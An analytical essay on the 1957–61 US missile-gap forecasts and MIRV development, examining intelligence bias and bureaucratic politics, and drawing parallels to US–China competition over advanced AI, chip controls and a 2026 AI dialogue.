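In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and that autumn it launched the first two artificial satellites, Sputniks I and II. On 7 November, four days after the second launch, an advisory panel reported to the National Security Council. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the panel, its study grew out of a proposal for civil defence shelters. The *Gaither Report* (1957), named after the panel's chairman, warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy almost all of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American bomber force. The panel wanted to raise the planned American ICBM force from 80 missiles to 600.

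In December the intelligence agencies produced their own forecast, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They expected the Soviet Union to have up to 10 prototype missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought it could have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first 10.

The analysts used 500 missiles, a number they called arbitrary, to illustrate a "substantial" capability, and worked out whether Soviet industry could produce that many. They had no evidence that the Soviet Union was planning such a force. But they also wrote that it would seek a substantial capability as fast as possible. Together, the two statements amounted to a prediction of 500 missiles by 1962 at the latest, although the analysts had shown only that such a force was feasible.

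In *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history the CIA has declassified, Parkinson and Potter compare the later forecasts with the number of launchers that analysts eventually established. All the forecasts below are for mid-1963.

| Date of forecast | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | low end of main estimate |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
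| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | about 250 | same as main estimate |
| Actual number | 91 | | |

The forecasts for earlier dates were less accurate. In February 1960 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have between 140 and 200 launchers by mid-1961, but it had four. The belief was false, but that alone does not show that anyone reasoned badly.

### What a careful reasoner could have believed in 1958

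The analysts had good reasons to expect rapid progress. Since mid-1953 the Soviet Union had fired at least 300 shorter-range missiles, 22 of them in August 1957 alone. The Sputniks showed that it could build very powerful rockets, and its planners could direct industry towards their highest priorities. The analysts thought that ICBM tests could increase to three or four a month.

Soviet missile tests came much more slowly than the agencies had expected. In November 1958 a committee of missile specialists reviewed the forecast in the United States Intelligence Board's *Status of the Soviet ICBM Development Program* (1958). It listed two possible missile tests in 1957 and five missile tests in 1958, none since July, and was highly confident that it had not missed any. The committee conceded that the agencies had been wrong to expect frequent tests and had too little evidence to judge the size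 or pace of the Soviet programme, but it left the forecast almost unchanged. It said that the first 10 missiles would probably appear in the second half of 1959, and that there could still be 500 by late 1961 or 1962.

This was partly defensible. The agencies had found no firm sign of mass production or of launch sites, but the committee reasoned that even a programme that would become very large would still be too small to detect. If an analyst would expect to find nothing whether the programme was large or small, finding nothing should not change her estimate of its size.

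The committee interpreted the tests less well. It concluded that the Soviet Union had planned the slow rate, but also that the rate would have to rise for the forecast to come true. The slow planned rate was therefore some evidence of a less urgent programme. But the CIA's member of the committee could find no reasonable explanation for the drop in testing except that the Soviet Union was setting missiles aside to test with the rest of the weapon system. If frequent tests are taken as a sign of urgency and infrequent tests as a sign that the missiles are close to deployment, no record of testing can lower the forecast.

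The committee also had to judge whether the Soviet Union cared more about missiles or space flight, and it had no evidence that settled the question. It judged that missiles mattered more to the Soviets, partly because missiles were the more serious threat to the United States. That threat was poor evidence of what Soviet leaders wanted, even though it gave Americans good reason to worry.

A careful reasoner in 1958 could therefore have believed that the Soviets might have 500 missiles by 1962, and that the United States should make its bombers less vulnerable in case they did. But she had no good grounds for thinking that number likely. British analysts, who saw much the same raw intelligence, forecast the Soviet ICBM force more accurately. But they did poorly on shorter-range Soviet missiles, so they may just have started from assumptions that suited the ICBM case better.

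### When finding nothing became evidence

By 1960 the agencies had searched much harder but still found no launchers outside the test range. Parkinson and Potter describe a panel of outside experts that had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but there had been 15 when it met in August 1959. The panel decided that the Soviet programme was "deliberate", and the agencies stopped describing it as a possible crash programme. They still forecast hundreds of launchers, because they based the numbers on what one or two missile factories could produce.

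In April 1960 a working group finished sorting about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, used American experience of building missile sites to estimate that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers. American U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, which could explain why nobody had seen a launcher, but it was much harder to explain why nobody had found any trace of so many workers.

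An example with invented numbers shows how finding nothing could be stronger evidence in 1960 than in 1958. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the Soviet programme is large. In 1958 she would expect to find nothing whether it was large or small, so finding nothing should not change her estimate. Suppose that by 1960 the chance of finding nothing is 30 per cent if the programme is large and 90 per cent if it is small. In 100 such cases, she would find nothing in 21 of the 70 with large programmes and 27 of the 30 with small ones. If she finds nothing in 1960, she should therefore lower her estimate to 21 in 48, or about 44 per cent.

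In August 1960, however, the main forecast for mid-1963 was still 400, and the Air Force had raised its own from 640 to 700. This failure to respond is better evidence of bias than the size of the original error. The analysts did have one excuse, because the Soviet Union had shot down a U-2 on 1 May, which ended the flights that might have settled the question.

American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, said that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to create the impression of a great missile force. CIA analysts had helped Khrushchev do this in June 1959, when they accepted as fact his claim that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs. He had as much reason to make that claim with a handful of missiles as with hundreds, so the analysts should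 have given it very little weight. The same point bears on present claims about a rival's lead in AI.

*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (21 September 1961), the intelligence estimate that ended the controversy, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The intelligence agencies now thought that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. Earlier analysts had seen continued testing of the first model and inferred that the Soviet Union would deploy it widely. Parkinson and Potter call this inference mistaken but based on the strongest evidence available.

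### Jervis on misperception

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), his main work on such errors, Robert Jervis explains why leaders have to read new information through old beliefs, the habit that Kahler discusses. Most evidence about other states is ambiguous, and someone who revised her views with every report would never understand anything. The danger is that people settle on a view too early and then count evidence as support for it even when that evidence fits a rival view equally well. The CIA member's explanation of the slow tests is a good example.

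To claim that leaders misperceived a rival, Jervis only has to compare their belief with the facts. The forecast was 140 to 200 missiles, and the actual number was four. But if he claims that leaders held on to a belief for too long, he needs some idea of how far the evidence should have moved them. He is aware of this difficulty, and in a note to *Rational Deterrence* (1989) he points readers to a debate about whether such habits of mind are really irrational.

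In another note in that article, Jervis distinguishes the claim that a policy was an adequate way to reach a goal from the much stronger claim that it was the best way, which requires comparing it with all the alternatives. This distinction suggests that the standard for judging the forecasts can be modest. A critic has to show only that the evidence of 1960 should have lowered them, not by how much.

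A researcher who has enough separate judgements to check may not have to reconstruct the evidence behind them. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, describes overconfidence as consistently attaching too much certainty to one's judgements. If an official is 90 per cent sure of each of 100 unrelated claims and only 60 turn out to be true, she is overconfident, whatever her evidence was. This test still relies on the standard that people should be right about as often as they expect to be. It is hard to apply to the missile gap because the forecasts of 1957 to 1961 repeated one error, so they do not count as many independent forecasts.

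Wohlstetter (1974) found that American analysts, after exaggerating Soviet missile strength during the three years or so of the missile gap, spent a far longer period underestimating how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy.

### Did the agencies believe what suited them?

Psychologists call a bias motivated when it comes from what people want to be true rather than from the way they handle information. The political scientist Jonathan Renshon (2009) treats the missile gap as a case of biased overestimation, and the table of forecasts gives some support to the view that the bias was motivated. The Air Force, which would receive most of the new American missiles, made the highest forecasts, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, made the lowest. The estimate of August 1960 carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter think served the short-term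 interests of the services.

Two facts do not fit this explanation well. The State Department had no missiles to buy, yet in June 1961 it forecast 200 to 450 Soviet launchers for mid-1963, more than the main estimate did. The Air Force also responded to evidence, cutting its forecast for mid-1963 by more than half between June and September 1961, although its new figure was still far too high.

The Army and Navy gave the most accurate estimates, but they too had a motive for their figures. Under a test of accuracy such as Mercer's, they would count as successful whether they had reasoned well or merely preferred a low number.

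Another possible explanation is mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do what one's own side would do. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) traces the inflated forecasts of the 1950s to this habit. In 1955 analysts predicted nearly 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960 because they expected the Soviet Union to follow the American example. Analysts could make this mistake without wanting a high figure. But reasoning from American experience was not always misleading. Inlow used it to show how odd the lack of construction workers was.

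### Why the build-up continued

In March 1961 President Kennedy's plans called for 600 Minuteman missiles. American intelligence agencies had predicted in their latest main forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 launchers by mid-1963. In September they reduced that forecast to about 100, but the planned number of Minuteman missiles rose to 800 in the budget of January 1962, 950 a year later and 1,000 the year after that. The planned American advantage grew from about 3:2 to about 10:1, though these ratios are rough because the American totals were for later years than the Soviet forecasts.

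A false belief about existing Soviet missiles cannot explain this growth. Secrecy cannot explain it either, since the columnist Joseph Alsop published the main finding of the September estimate within four days. Plans based on the old figures might have taken a few months to change, but that delay would not explain increases in three successive budgets.

Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), attributes the size of the missile force largely to bargaining among the administration, the Air Force and Congress. Air Force generals had publicly challenged Eisenhower's defence policy, and Parkinson and Potter name four influential senators who supported them, including Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, who became president and vice-president in 1961. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* treats the episode as an example of how election politics can distort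 the assessment of threats. The intelligence was no longer distorted after 1961, but Kennedy had campaigned on the gap and would have found it awkward to build fewer missiles than he had promised.

In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam writes that White House advisers told Kennedy 450 missiles would do the same job as 950. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, agreed with them but asked for 950 because he thought it was the smallest number he could take to Congress without being savaged. If the story is accurate, McNamara chose a larger force than he thought the country's security required, and not because he held a false belief about Soviet missiles or had misread the evidence.

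If Congress would have responded to a smaller request by imposing an even larger force, 950 missiles may have been the best McNamara could get. He would then have been in much the same position as the prime minister whose legislature would not let him hold back. But if the United States is treated as a single decision-maker, 500 of those missiles were a distortion caused by domestic politics.

The main rival explanation is that the United States built missiles as insurance against future Soviet growth. In September 1961 the agencies still believed that the Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers, but they declined to forecast beyond mid-1963. They expected 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by then and thought that the Soviet Union could add 100 or possibly 150 a year from about that time. Those rates would have produced a force of between 475 and 725 by mid-1967. The Soviet force did grow,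 and a later estimate, also published by the State Department, put it at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964.

Insurance can be worth buying even when the danger is unlikely. Suppose 400 extra missiles cost 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 10 units if the Soviet Union built a large force. They are worth buying as long as the chance of a large force is above 10 per cent. If new intelligence lowers that chance from 60 per cent to 20 per cent, they are still worth buying.

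This calculation shows that the government could reasonably have kept to a plan after the correction, but not why the plan should grow as the danger shrank. Even the top of the projected range, 725, was well below 1,000, and the United States also had bombers and missile submarines. The agencies also thought they would detect the construction needed for such a fast Soviet build-up. The government could therefore have kept its factories ready and ordered more missiles if that construction began. This would have carried some risk, because the agencies claimed good coverage of only a little more than half the area where ICBMs were most likely to be.

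All these comparisons assume that the United States needed missiles in proportion to Soviet ones. In *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, a symposium introduced by Payne (2021), David Trachtenberg reported on interviews with more than a dozen former senior officials, none of whom said that the United States had wanted to match Soviet weapons in number or type. Both men work for an institute that argues against American nuclear restraint, and hindsight can distort such memories, but the point is fair, since a planner might instead have wanted enough missiles to destroy the Soviet nuclear forces on the ground.

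For that purpose, the relevant targets included the shorter-range Soviet missiles aimed mostly at Europe. The September estimate put these at 350 to 450 launchers by 1962–63, and the expected ICBMs bring the total to 425 to 575. Two American missiles per launcher, to allow for failures, would require 850 to 1,150 missiles, which looks like a rational case for 1,000.

But the Soviet launchers stood close together in the open. In the western Soviet Union the agencies counted about 300 launch pads at 75 sites, or four to a site. If one warhead could destroy a whole site, and the other launchers were grouped in the same way, between 200 and 300 missiles would have been enough. Airfields, submarine bases and any launchers the Soviet Union later protected underground would have raised the number again. A planner who wanted only to deter an attack would have needed far fewer missiles than one who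 hoped to disarm the attacker. McNamara moved from the aim of disarming towards deterrence while the United States was still deploying the missiles.

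## Multiple-warhead missiles, 1964–1975

In late 1964 McNamara's Defense Department decided to develop missiles that could each carry several warheads and send them to different targets. These warheads are called MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). By 1967 the United States had stopped adding long-range missiles to its force, but it was preparing to add thousands of warheads. It deployed its first MIRVs in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed about five years later.

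Scholars have attributed MIRVs to Soviet missile defences, bargaining inside the Pentagon, the momentum of technology and the work of missile engineers. They also disagree about whether the United States made a mistake, although they accept most of the same facts.

### Why several warheads favour striking first

The warheads ride on a small manoeuvring stage called a bus. After the main rocket burns out, the bus steers onto one course and releases a warhead, then changes its speed and direction slightly and releases the next. In *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*, edited by Krepon, Wheeler and Mason (2016), Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin contrast this with the American Polaris A-3 missile of 1964, which carried three warheads but could not aim them separately, so they scattered like shrapnel.

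Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and a warhead fired at a silo has a 0.7 chance of destroying it. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 1,000 destroys about 700 silos, or 0.7 for each missile fired. The attacker then has no missiles left, and the victim has about 300.

If each missile instead carries three warheads, the attacker can fire two at each silo. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. The attack uses 2,000 warheads, carried by 667 missiles, and destroys about 910 silos, or 1.4 for each missile fired. The attacker then has 333 missiles left, and the victim has about 90.

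If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker cannot destroy more silos than the number of missiles it fires, however accurate they are. Putting several warheads on each missile removes that limit and makes each silo a more valuable target. In a crisis, both governments may then fear losing most of their missiles if they wait, even if neither wants a war.

The calculation assumes that the two warheads aimed at a silo succeed or fail independently. An attacker can make this more nearly true by using warheads from different missiles, so that one faulty rocket does not stop both. But the first explosion may destroy the second warhead as it arrives.

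The chance of 0.7 also depends on accuracy, which early MIRVs lacked. Milton Leitenberg's *The Origin of MIRV* cites a comparison that Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, gave Congress in 1967, in which ten 50-kiloton warheads would destroy ten times as many airfields or other unprotected targets as one 10-megaton warhead, but only 1.2 to 1.7 times as many hardened silos.

Missiles on submarines limit the argument further, because an attacker cannot easily find them. William Potter (1977) points out in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* that in 1969 submarine missiles made up nearly 30 per cent of the American force of missiles and long-range bombers, but less than 15 per cent of the Soviet force, which was about 75 per cent land-based missiles. The United States was also better at hunting submarines and had more favourable geography. Soviet planners therefore had more reason to fear American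 MIRVs than American planners had to fear Soviet ones.

### From the 1964 decision to the 1972 agreements

In 1961 and 1962, American planners found that they had more targets than missiles. The Air Force was already developing a smaller warhead, and the Navy was designing a successor to Polaris. During the budget review of autumn 1964, the Pentagon chose MIRVs for both services. The Air Force and Navy first flight-tested their new missiles in August 1968.

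| Missile | Based in | Deployed | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US) | Silos | 1970 | 3 |
| Poseidon (US) | Submarines | 1971 | Up to 14 |
| R-36M, or SS-18 (Soviet) | Silos | 1975 | 8 |
| UR-100N, or SS-19 (Soviet) | Silos | 1975 | 6 |
| MR-UR-100, or SS-17 (Soviet) | Silos | 1975 | 4 |

The Soviet government approved a heavy missile with MIRVs in 1969. It also had two design bureaus working on lighter ones, and planned to choose between them after flight tests. According to Arbatov and Dvorkin, each bureau had patrons high in the Soviet hierarchy, and the leadership adopted both missiles.

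The two governments began talks on limiting strategic arms in November 1969, when the United States was testing MIRVs but had not deployed any. In April 1970 the Americans proposed banning both tests and deployment, but demanded inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviets proposed banning production and deployment but allowing tests, which would have let them catch up.

Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official, had explained to a Senate subcommittee why the timing mattered. Each side could observe the other's missile tests from a distance, but once a country had tested multiple warheads, nobody could tell from outside how many a missile in its silo carried. Potter reports that most critics of MIRVs came to accept that testing had made a ban on deployment unverifiable.

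A ban on MIRVs was unusually hard to negotiate. While it was still easy to verify, it would have frozen an American lead. By the time the Soviet Union had caught up, neither side could have checked the other's compliance. The physicist Richard Garwin later recalled the American argument that Moscow would not give up a weapon that only the United States had tested. But he also said that the US government never really considered giving up MIRVs, and Leitenberg agrees.

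According to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race*, the 1972 agreements froze the number of missile launchers and strictly limited missile defences, but did not limit MIRVs. The Americans regarded MIRVs as compensation for the Soviet Union's larger number of launchers. Freezing launchers gave both sides a stronger reason to put more warheads on each one. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, reports that President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted a deal to improve relations with Moscow and cared little about its details.

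In November 1974 the two governments agreed in outline to let each side have 1,320 launchers with MIRVs, a limit high enough to leave their programmes largely intact. Kissinger told reporters soon afterwards that he wished he had thought through the consequences of MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

### Soviet missile defences

The usual explanation for MIRVs is that the United States needed more warheads to overwhelm the interceptor missiles the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. This explanation assumes a rational benchmark because it treats MIRVs as a sensible reply to a threat.

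Two officials told Congress that MIRVs did not begin as a response to Soviet missile defences. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, said in 1968 that planners had first wanted MIRVs to cover more targets and found only later that they would also work against defences. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, told a senator in 1969 that work on MIRVs had begun before the government knew of the missile-defence system around Moscow. Leitenberg concludes that the desire to cover more targets drove the programme.

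Defences still had some influence. Garwin says that McNamara wanted MIRVs in case the Soviet Union built a large defensive system. The Navy's new missile began in 1963 as a way to reach defended cities, a year before anyone added MIRVs to the design. The Navy later chose many small warheads for it over a few large ones, partly because the small ones would penetrate defences better.

MIRVs were supposed to counter missile defences, but the United States kept deploying them after the 1972 treaty limiting those defences had removed most of the threat. A cautious government might have done so in case the treaty collapsed, but caution about defences does not explain why the United States also spent heavily on accuracy, which does not help a warhead get past an interceptor.

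Some advocates of arms control made the broader claim that Americans regularly exaggerated Soviet forces and overreacted. But Wohlstetter found a long run of underestimates after the missile gap. In 42 of the 51 forecasts he checked, Soviet deployments exceeded the top of the predicted range. He also argues that a government can overestimate its rival without overreacting.

### Bargaining inside the Pentagon

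Theories of bureaucratic politics explain policy as the result of bargaining among officials and organisations that want different things. Graham Allison and Frederic Morris argued in 1975 that the goals and routines of the services and offices that develop American weapons shape those weapons more than simple theories of action and reaction allow. In *Making the MIRV*, published the same year, Ted Greenwood found that the programme succeeded because different groups could support it for different reasons.

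The military chiefs wanted many more Minuteman missiles and an American missile defence system. MIRVs let McNamara cover more targets without buying more missiles, and they also helped him argue that missile defence would not work.

The services were less keen. The Strategic Air Command preferred a single large warhead to several small ones. Air Force staff saw that MIRVs would weaken their case for more missiles, and accepted them only when that case was hopeless. Many naval officers regarded missile submarines as a distraction from ordinary naval warfare and feared for their shipbuilding budget. Nitze, then secretary of the navy, had to bring in outside pressure to get Poseidon approved.

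In another chapter of the same volume, Brendan Green and Austin Long conclude from this resistance that domestic politics did more to hold back silo-killing weapons than to promote them. They are right that the services did not force MIRVs on a reluctant government. But McNamara's office was bargaining too, and it offered MIRVs instead of more missiles. If the generals had not asked for more missiles, McNamara would have needed MIRVs less.

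Bureaucratic politics best explains the details of the weapon. Civilian officials wanted Poseidon to carry three large warheads that could destroy silos. The Navy office in charge of the missile did not want to rely on a warhead programme it shared with the Air Force. It produced a study favouring smaller warheads, and promised greater accuracy only as a "goal", so nobody could blame it for falling short. A historian can use this to explain why Poseidon carried up to 14 small warheads rather than three large ones, without deciding which design was better for the country.

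The Soviet decision to adopt both light missiles looks more like a domestic distortion. Arbatov and Dvorkin report that military experts preferred the missile with four warheads because a silo holding fewer warheads was a less attractive target. Their advice is a benchmark of sorts, since it shows that officials knew of a better option at the time. But the leaders also wanted as many warheads as possible, so the two bureaus' patrons may not have determined the outcome.

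### Technological momentum

Herbert York, a physicist and former Pentagon research director, argued in 1972 that no decision could have stopped MIRVs. Engineers had developed a similar manoeuvring stage for a space rocket that could put several satellites into different orbits. Other programmes contributed parts, and people and ideas moved between them. York thought that if the government had blocked one line of work, another would have led to MIRVs by about the same date.

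Leitenberg replies that the Pentagon had asked for a multiple-warhead weapon independently of the space programme, and that developing a weapon does not commit a government to deploying it. He points out that the Soviet Union had released a second vehicle from an orbiting spacecraft in its early Venus probes, but did not deploy MIRVs until the mid-1970s. Similarly, the Air Force kept cancelling a workable cruise missile because it threatened the case for a new bomber.

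York's evidence also supports a different conclusion. He says there were several arguments for deploying MIRVs, and that more than one of them would probably have been enough on its own. If so, the programme would have continued after any one argument was removed, and would have looked unstoppable to anyone who tried this. But officials would still have been deploying MIRVs for those reasons, and an agreement that addressed all of them might have stopped the programme.

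Momentum explains the timing better. Once engineers had shown that a MIRV would work, officials no longer had to gamble on an unproven idea, and their critics had less time to negotiate a ban. This explanation doesn't need a rational benchmark, because engineers can make a weapon easier to build whether it is useful or harmful.

### How missiles became accurate

Much of the danger of MIRVs came from better guidance. According to calculations that Leitenberg cites, a 50-kiloton warhead that typically lands within an eighth of a mile of its target has about a 62 per cent chance of destroying a silo of the kind the Soviet Union was building in the early 1970s. In the standard formula, doubling the typical miss raises the silo's chance of survival from about 38 per cent to the fourth root of that figure, about 79 per cent, so the warhead's chance of destroying it falls to about 21 per cent.

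In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie attributes this improvement to laboratories, firms, military services and strategists, who made accuracy a goal, found money for it and agreed on tests to measure it. He denies that missiles became more accurate because technology naturally improves or because rational states simply asked for better weapons. Airlines used similar navigation equipment, but once it was accurate enough for them, their suppliers worked on cost and reliability instead.

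The Navy's missiles show how such an explanation works. Nixon gave up a plan for Poseidon to steer by sighting a star after members of Congress who opposed silo-killing weapons pressed him to disavow them. For the next missile, Trident I, civilian officials asked for the same accuracy at twice the range. Green and Long explain that this disguised a demand for more accuracy as one for more range, and that the Navy office finally had to adopt star-sighting.

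MacKenzie doesn't need a rational benchmark to explain why missiles became accurate. He needs comparisons, but he can compare missiles with airliners, or the Navy with the Air Force, and none of these has to represent the best policy. His method would be the same if greater accuracy had made everyone safer.

A benchmark is harder for him to avoid when he denies that states' needs explain missile accuracy. He can show that officials disagreed about what the country needed, or that engineers promoted a technique before anyone had a military use for it. But in either case, a single, well-informed decision-maker might still have wanted accurate missiles. To say that the engineers and their allies led the country away from its interests, he would have to show what those interests required.

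Green and Long draw on MacKenzie's book and some of the same evidence but reach a very different conclusion. They see the civilian officials who demanded accuracy as the state responding to its international position, whereas MacKenzie sees them as one more group with its own beliefs and methods. The archives alone cannot settle this disagreement because it is partly about whether to treat the state as a unitary actor.

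### Was the stalemate secure?

Glaser's 2004 article includes the American nuclear arsenal of the Cold War among its cases, and his theory gives good grounds for judging MIRVs suboptimal. He thinks nuclear weapons favour the defender because a country can still retaliate after an attack, as both sides could by the late 1960s. MIRVs aimed at silos could not remove the Soviet ability to retaliate, but they could make Soviet leaders fear a first strike and copy the weapon.

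On this view, a rational United States would have pressed for a ban before it finished its tests. It could at least have kept MIRVs off land-based missiles. Potter thinks MIRVs on submarines may have made deterrence more stable, since they increased the number of warheads that would survive an attack. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, said that the United States could suffer a devastating first strike and still kill over 30 per cent of the Soviet population.

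The government also had a warning from 1962, when scientists at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that advised the Pentagon, said that MIRVs might make a first strike realistic. American analysts later expected Soviet MIRVs as early as 1971, so officials had little reason to count on a long monopoly.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), deny that a nuclear stalemate is so easy to achieve or so hard to lose. An arsenal that is safe today may become vulnerable when a rival finds better ways to locate and destroy it, so a prudent state keeps competing. Green also argues, in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), that American leaders had good reason to doubt the stalemate, and that the United States could gain from competing on the quality of weapons because it had better technology.

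In private, American officials discussed what a first strike could achieve. Kissinger remarked in April 1974 that only the United States could gain from one, because most Soviet missiles were on land. That same year, he publicly regretted his earlier neglect of MIRVs. In 1976 two State Department officials warned him that, with a planned new missile, an American first strike in the mid-1980s might destroy nearly 90 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads.

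These officials used the figure as an argument against the missile, and the surviving tenth could still have destroyed many cities. Whether the ability to destroy the other 90 per cent was worth having depends on US goals. A 1974 article reprinted in the Congressional Record identifies two official goals under McNamara, which were to be able to destroy Soviet society in retaliation and to limit the damage to the United States if war came. Silo-killing MIRVs added little to the first goal but might have served the second.

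Suppose the chance of nuclear war without silo-killing weapons is *q*, and the weapons would raise it by *d* but prevent a share *f* of the damage if war came. If we ignore their cost, the weapons reduce the expected damage when (*q* + *d*)(1 − *f*) < *q*, or *d* < *qf*/(1 − *f*).

If *q* is 1 per cent and the weapons would prevent 20 per cent of the damage, they are worth having if they raise the chance of war by less than 0.25 of a percentage point. If they would prevent only 5 per cent, the limit falls to about 0.05 of a percentage point. Glaser's theory implies that *f* was close to zero and *d* was positive. Lieber, Press and Green think *f* was large enough to matter, or might become so. If the weapons also helped to deter Soviet aggression, *d* could even be negative.

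Some officials wanted these weapons for the impression they would make. Schlesinger did not think a Soviet attack on American silos was reasonable, but he worried that "simple people" would compare the numbers and think the United States was behind. Green and Long show that Nixon and Kissinger had similar fears about allies. If allies would have drifted away, a rational government had to take their beliefs into account, even if those beliefs were wrong. But it could also have tried to correct them. A study for President Ford included the option of publicly explaining why differences in numbers did not matter, but officials who favoured this approach usually lost the argument.

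### Evidence that could decide the dispute

Estimates of *f* depend on how many Soviet weapons would have survived an American attack. The most useful evidence would be records of how reliably the American navy could track Soviet submarines and how quickly Soviet crews could launch missiles after a warning. If tracking usually succeeded and launches were slow, the stalemate was more fragile than Glaser's theory assumes. A 1978 government review concluded that the United States could not then meaningfully limit damage to its society, but the reviewers were reluctant to give up the aim. This suggests that MIRVs had not yet broken the stalemate, though it doesn't count against the hope that later weapons might.

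Historians also need to know what officials believed when they made each decision. Milne's (2017) dissertation, based on American and Soviet archives, examines whether leaders accepted mutual vulnerability as lasting or tried to escape it. Most of the private remarks that Green and Long quote date from 1969 or later. They can help explain why Nixon and his successors kept MIRVs and made them more accurate, but they are weak evidence about why McNamara ordered them in 1964. Papers from his Pentagon would show whether officials expected to be able to limit damage or mainly wanted a cheap substitute for more missiles.

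The case for Glaser's preferred policy also depends on whether Moscow would have accepted a ban. The Soviet government approved its own heavy missile with MIRVs in 1969, after the first American tests but before any American deployment. That timing fits both a reply to the United States and a plan it would have followed anyway. A review by South Asian Voices calls for independent research into why the Soviet Union developed and deployed MIRVs. The American decision to continue would look much more like a mistake if Soviet records showed that the leadership would have stopped in return for an American halt to testing. But if the leadership had already settled on MIRVs, restraint would have left the United States behind for several years.

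Soviet plans for launching missiles on warning would be especially informative. If American MIRVs led Soviet commanders to prepare to fire before their silos were hit, an American first strike might have hit many empty silos, which lowers *f*. Those preparations would also have made a false alarm more likely to start a war, which raises *d*.

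## Competition between the United States and China over advanced AI

During the Cold War, American officials could eventually count Soviet missiles and observe their tests. The American and Chinese governments know much less about each other's work on AI, because most of the progress is in code, data and computing centres that outsiders cannot easily assess. The two countries are competing partly over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people. Neither term has a settled definition.

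### Chip controls and the AI dialogue

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*. The United States has also restricted China's access to advanced computer chips, and it tightened these controls on 16 November 2026. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from using the chips through data centres in those countries, and it exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The same week, Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

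When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official announcements, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government calls them an "AI Dialogue".

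The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. It adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision made with AI. In the Chinese state news agency's account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes, Xi says only that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. In a speech in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States would oppose any "globalist regulation" of AI. Officials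 still had to settle the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, and the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

None of these commitments limits how capable a system either country may build, or how quickly.

### Is China racing for AGI?

Americans who oppose slowing down usually argue that China would not slow down too. As evidence, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba. Wu had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). His announcement is good evidence of Alibaba's stated aims, but weak evidence of what the Chinese government wants.

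In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Karl Mueller suggests that China may instead be a "fast follower". It would let the Americans reach AGI first, obtain the results by espionage, and try to put them to better use. Mueller offers this as a conjecture, without evidence that it is Chinese policy.

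Much of the available evidence fits both the view that China is racing the United States to build advanced AI and the view that it is a fast follower. The Chinese company DeepSeek has built models that compete with Western ones on important tests, which shows that China has capable developers but not what the government wants from them. Beijing's anger about chip controls also fits both views, because a fast follower needs chips too. Xi could call for human control of AI whether or not his government is racing.

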